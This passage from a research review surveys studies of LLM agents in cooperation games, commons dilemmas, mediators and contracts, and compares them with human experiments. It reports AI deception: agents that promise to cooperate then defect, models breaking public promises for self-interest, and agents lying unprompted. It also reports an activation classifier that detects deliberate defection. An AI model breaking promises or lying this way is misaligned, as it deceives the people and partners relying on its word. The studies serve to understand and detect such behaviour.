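The team also looked for signs of deception inside the model. When a deceptive agent promised to cooperate and then defected, its written reasoning did not show whether the defection was deliberate or accidental. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity told the two apart perfectly. This recalls Gauthier's "translucent" people, whose intentions others can partly read. However, the classifier used activity from the moment the model named its action, so it may have detected the chosen action rather than a plan to deceive.

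### How far models respond to one another

An announcement can change what agents do only if they respond to what they expect from others, and in some games they hardly respond. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models play a version of Milinski's climate game, in which a group that misses its target may lose everything. The models couldn't send messages. People reached the target more often when the risk was higher, but four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk.

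The models also responded poorly to their partners. Some played with five scripted partners who never paid anything, which put the target out of reach. The best response was to pay nothing, but no model consistently did so. Telling agents that only their own payoff mattered reduced most models' contributions when there was no risk, so part of their apparent generosity came from the instructions. An agent that pays its share whatever happens can look like a conditional cooperator when it plays with copies of itself, but another player's pledge would have little effect on what it pays.

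Models behave more like conditional cooperators when they plan a strategy in advance. For *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models describe strategies in words and then turn them into programs. Half of the prompts were for strategies that served the group and half were for selfish ones. In a four-player public-goods game, the typical group-minded program from Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini followed something close to the rule "cooperate if at least one of the other three players cooperated in the previous round." The typical one from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was closer to cooperating only if all three had. These programs couldn't read one another's code, unlike those in a program equilibrium.

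In a game with a shrinking resource, the programs responded mostly to the remaining stock rather than to the other players. An agent that follows such a program will catch fewer fish when stocks are low, but news that others are holding back won't affect it much.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and attitude earned the most. The table shows the population's final outcome on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best (100%).

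| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies took over in the large groups. In small groups, a few cooperators often ended up together and did well enough for others to copy them. The agents saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round and couldn't send messages, so it is unknown whether announcements would have kept selfish strategies from taking over in the large groups.

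Some failures to protect a resource have little to do with mistrust. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model share an energy reserve for 24 rounds without communication. The agents needed 11 kWh a round from it. They preserved the reserve when its maximum renewal rate was at least 11 kWh a round, but overused it when that rate was 10 or 9.17 kWh. At 9.17 kWh, the reserve's average shortfall below the level at which it renews fastest was 39% with GPT-5.4-mini, 46% with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and 58% with Grok-4.3.

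The agents could have avoided this by using less electricity or sharing more of their own surplus. According to the paper's calculations, even purely selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they had valued later rounds enough. Messages might help such agents plan ahead, as they seem to have done in GovSim, but others' promises of restraint wouldn't by themselves make an agent less short-sighted.

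### Newer models and binding agreements

Recent models defect almost every time when they play a dilemma only once. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models or settings, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on four dilemmas. Only the much older GPT-4o often cooperated. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points, so the others may have defected because they followed instructions well.

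The team then added arrangements that give selfish players a reason to cooperate. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a longer history that includes partners' partners | 23% |
| New partners each round, with only the partner's own history | 32% |
| Same partners in every round | 59% |
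| A mediator that acts for players who accept it | 70% |
| A contract with payments that depend on actions | 80% |

The mediator works like a conditional offer, since it can cooperate on an agent's behalf if all the other agents also accept mediation, and defect otherwise. As with the binding pledges in Auckland, agents did better when they could commit themselves without risking exploitation. Tewolde and colleagues didn't test free conversation, so we can't tell from their results how much of this gain could come from talk alone.

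When agents got a new partner each round, they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. In Duffy and Feltovich's prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, people cooperated more when they could see their partner's past actions.

Newer models also break promises, as the subtitle of *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) states: "Frontier LLMs easily break public promises for self-interest". In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) let agents in a resource game declare whom they would attack next. Some agents made false declarations although nobody had told them they could. The declarations still lowered the risk that the agents would die out, but they didn't reduce the fighting.

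### People and models in the same orchard

In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) compared people with GPT-4 agents. Both picked apples from six trees on a screen. Apples grew back faster when more remained on a tree, and a tree disappeared for good when somebody took its last apple. A computer-controlled player harvested greedily throughout, and the experimenters removed apples at random in one to three shocks per game.

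People with voice messages protected the orchard best, but people without them did nearly as well. The agents did much worse in silence and improved considerably when they could send text, though they never reached the human level. People may have left the last apples on a tree, while the agents tended to eat them. Silent people did badly in Janssen's grid game, so their good performance here may depend on the game. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of talk, because players could attack one another, and those who communicated may have used this to keep the greedy player away from the trees. The agents worked from written descriptions of the screen, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

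Similar behaviour in people and models is weak evidence that the causes are the same. Language models learn from text that includes accounts of the prisoner's dilemma, Hardin's pasture and many of the human experiments, so a model that cooperates after an exchange of promises may be reproducing what was in that text. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models in their study did best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it appears so often in the training text. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a benchmark in which even the strongest models matched twenty datasets on human behaviour only modestly.

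The Gemma agents assigned a deceptive character lied because a line in their prompt suggested it, so their rate of lying shows how the model follows that line, not how often agents in general would lie. The experiment is more informative about what happens to a group once it contains a liar. Repeated runs don't show how agents in general would behave, because fifteen games between copies of one model are more like fifteen sessions with the same few people than a sample of a population.

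Results from small models also can't be assumed to hold for large ones. In GovSim, the larger models were much better at sustaining the fish stock, probably because they could work out the consequences of overuse. But a model that reasons well can also work out that defecting gives it a higher payoff in a dilemma played once, as most of the models in *CoopEval* did. A more capable model might recognise the deceiver in the cleaning game, or it might play that role more skilfully.
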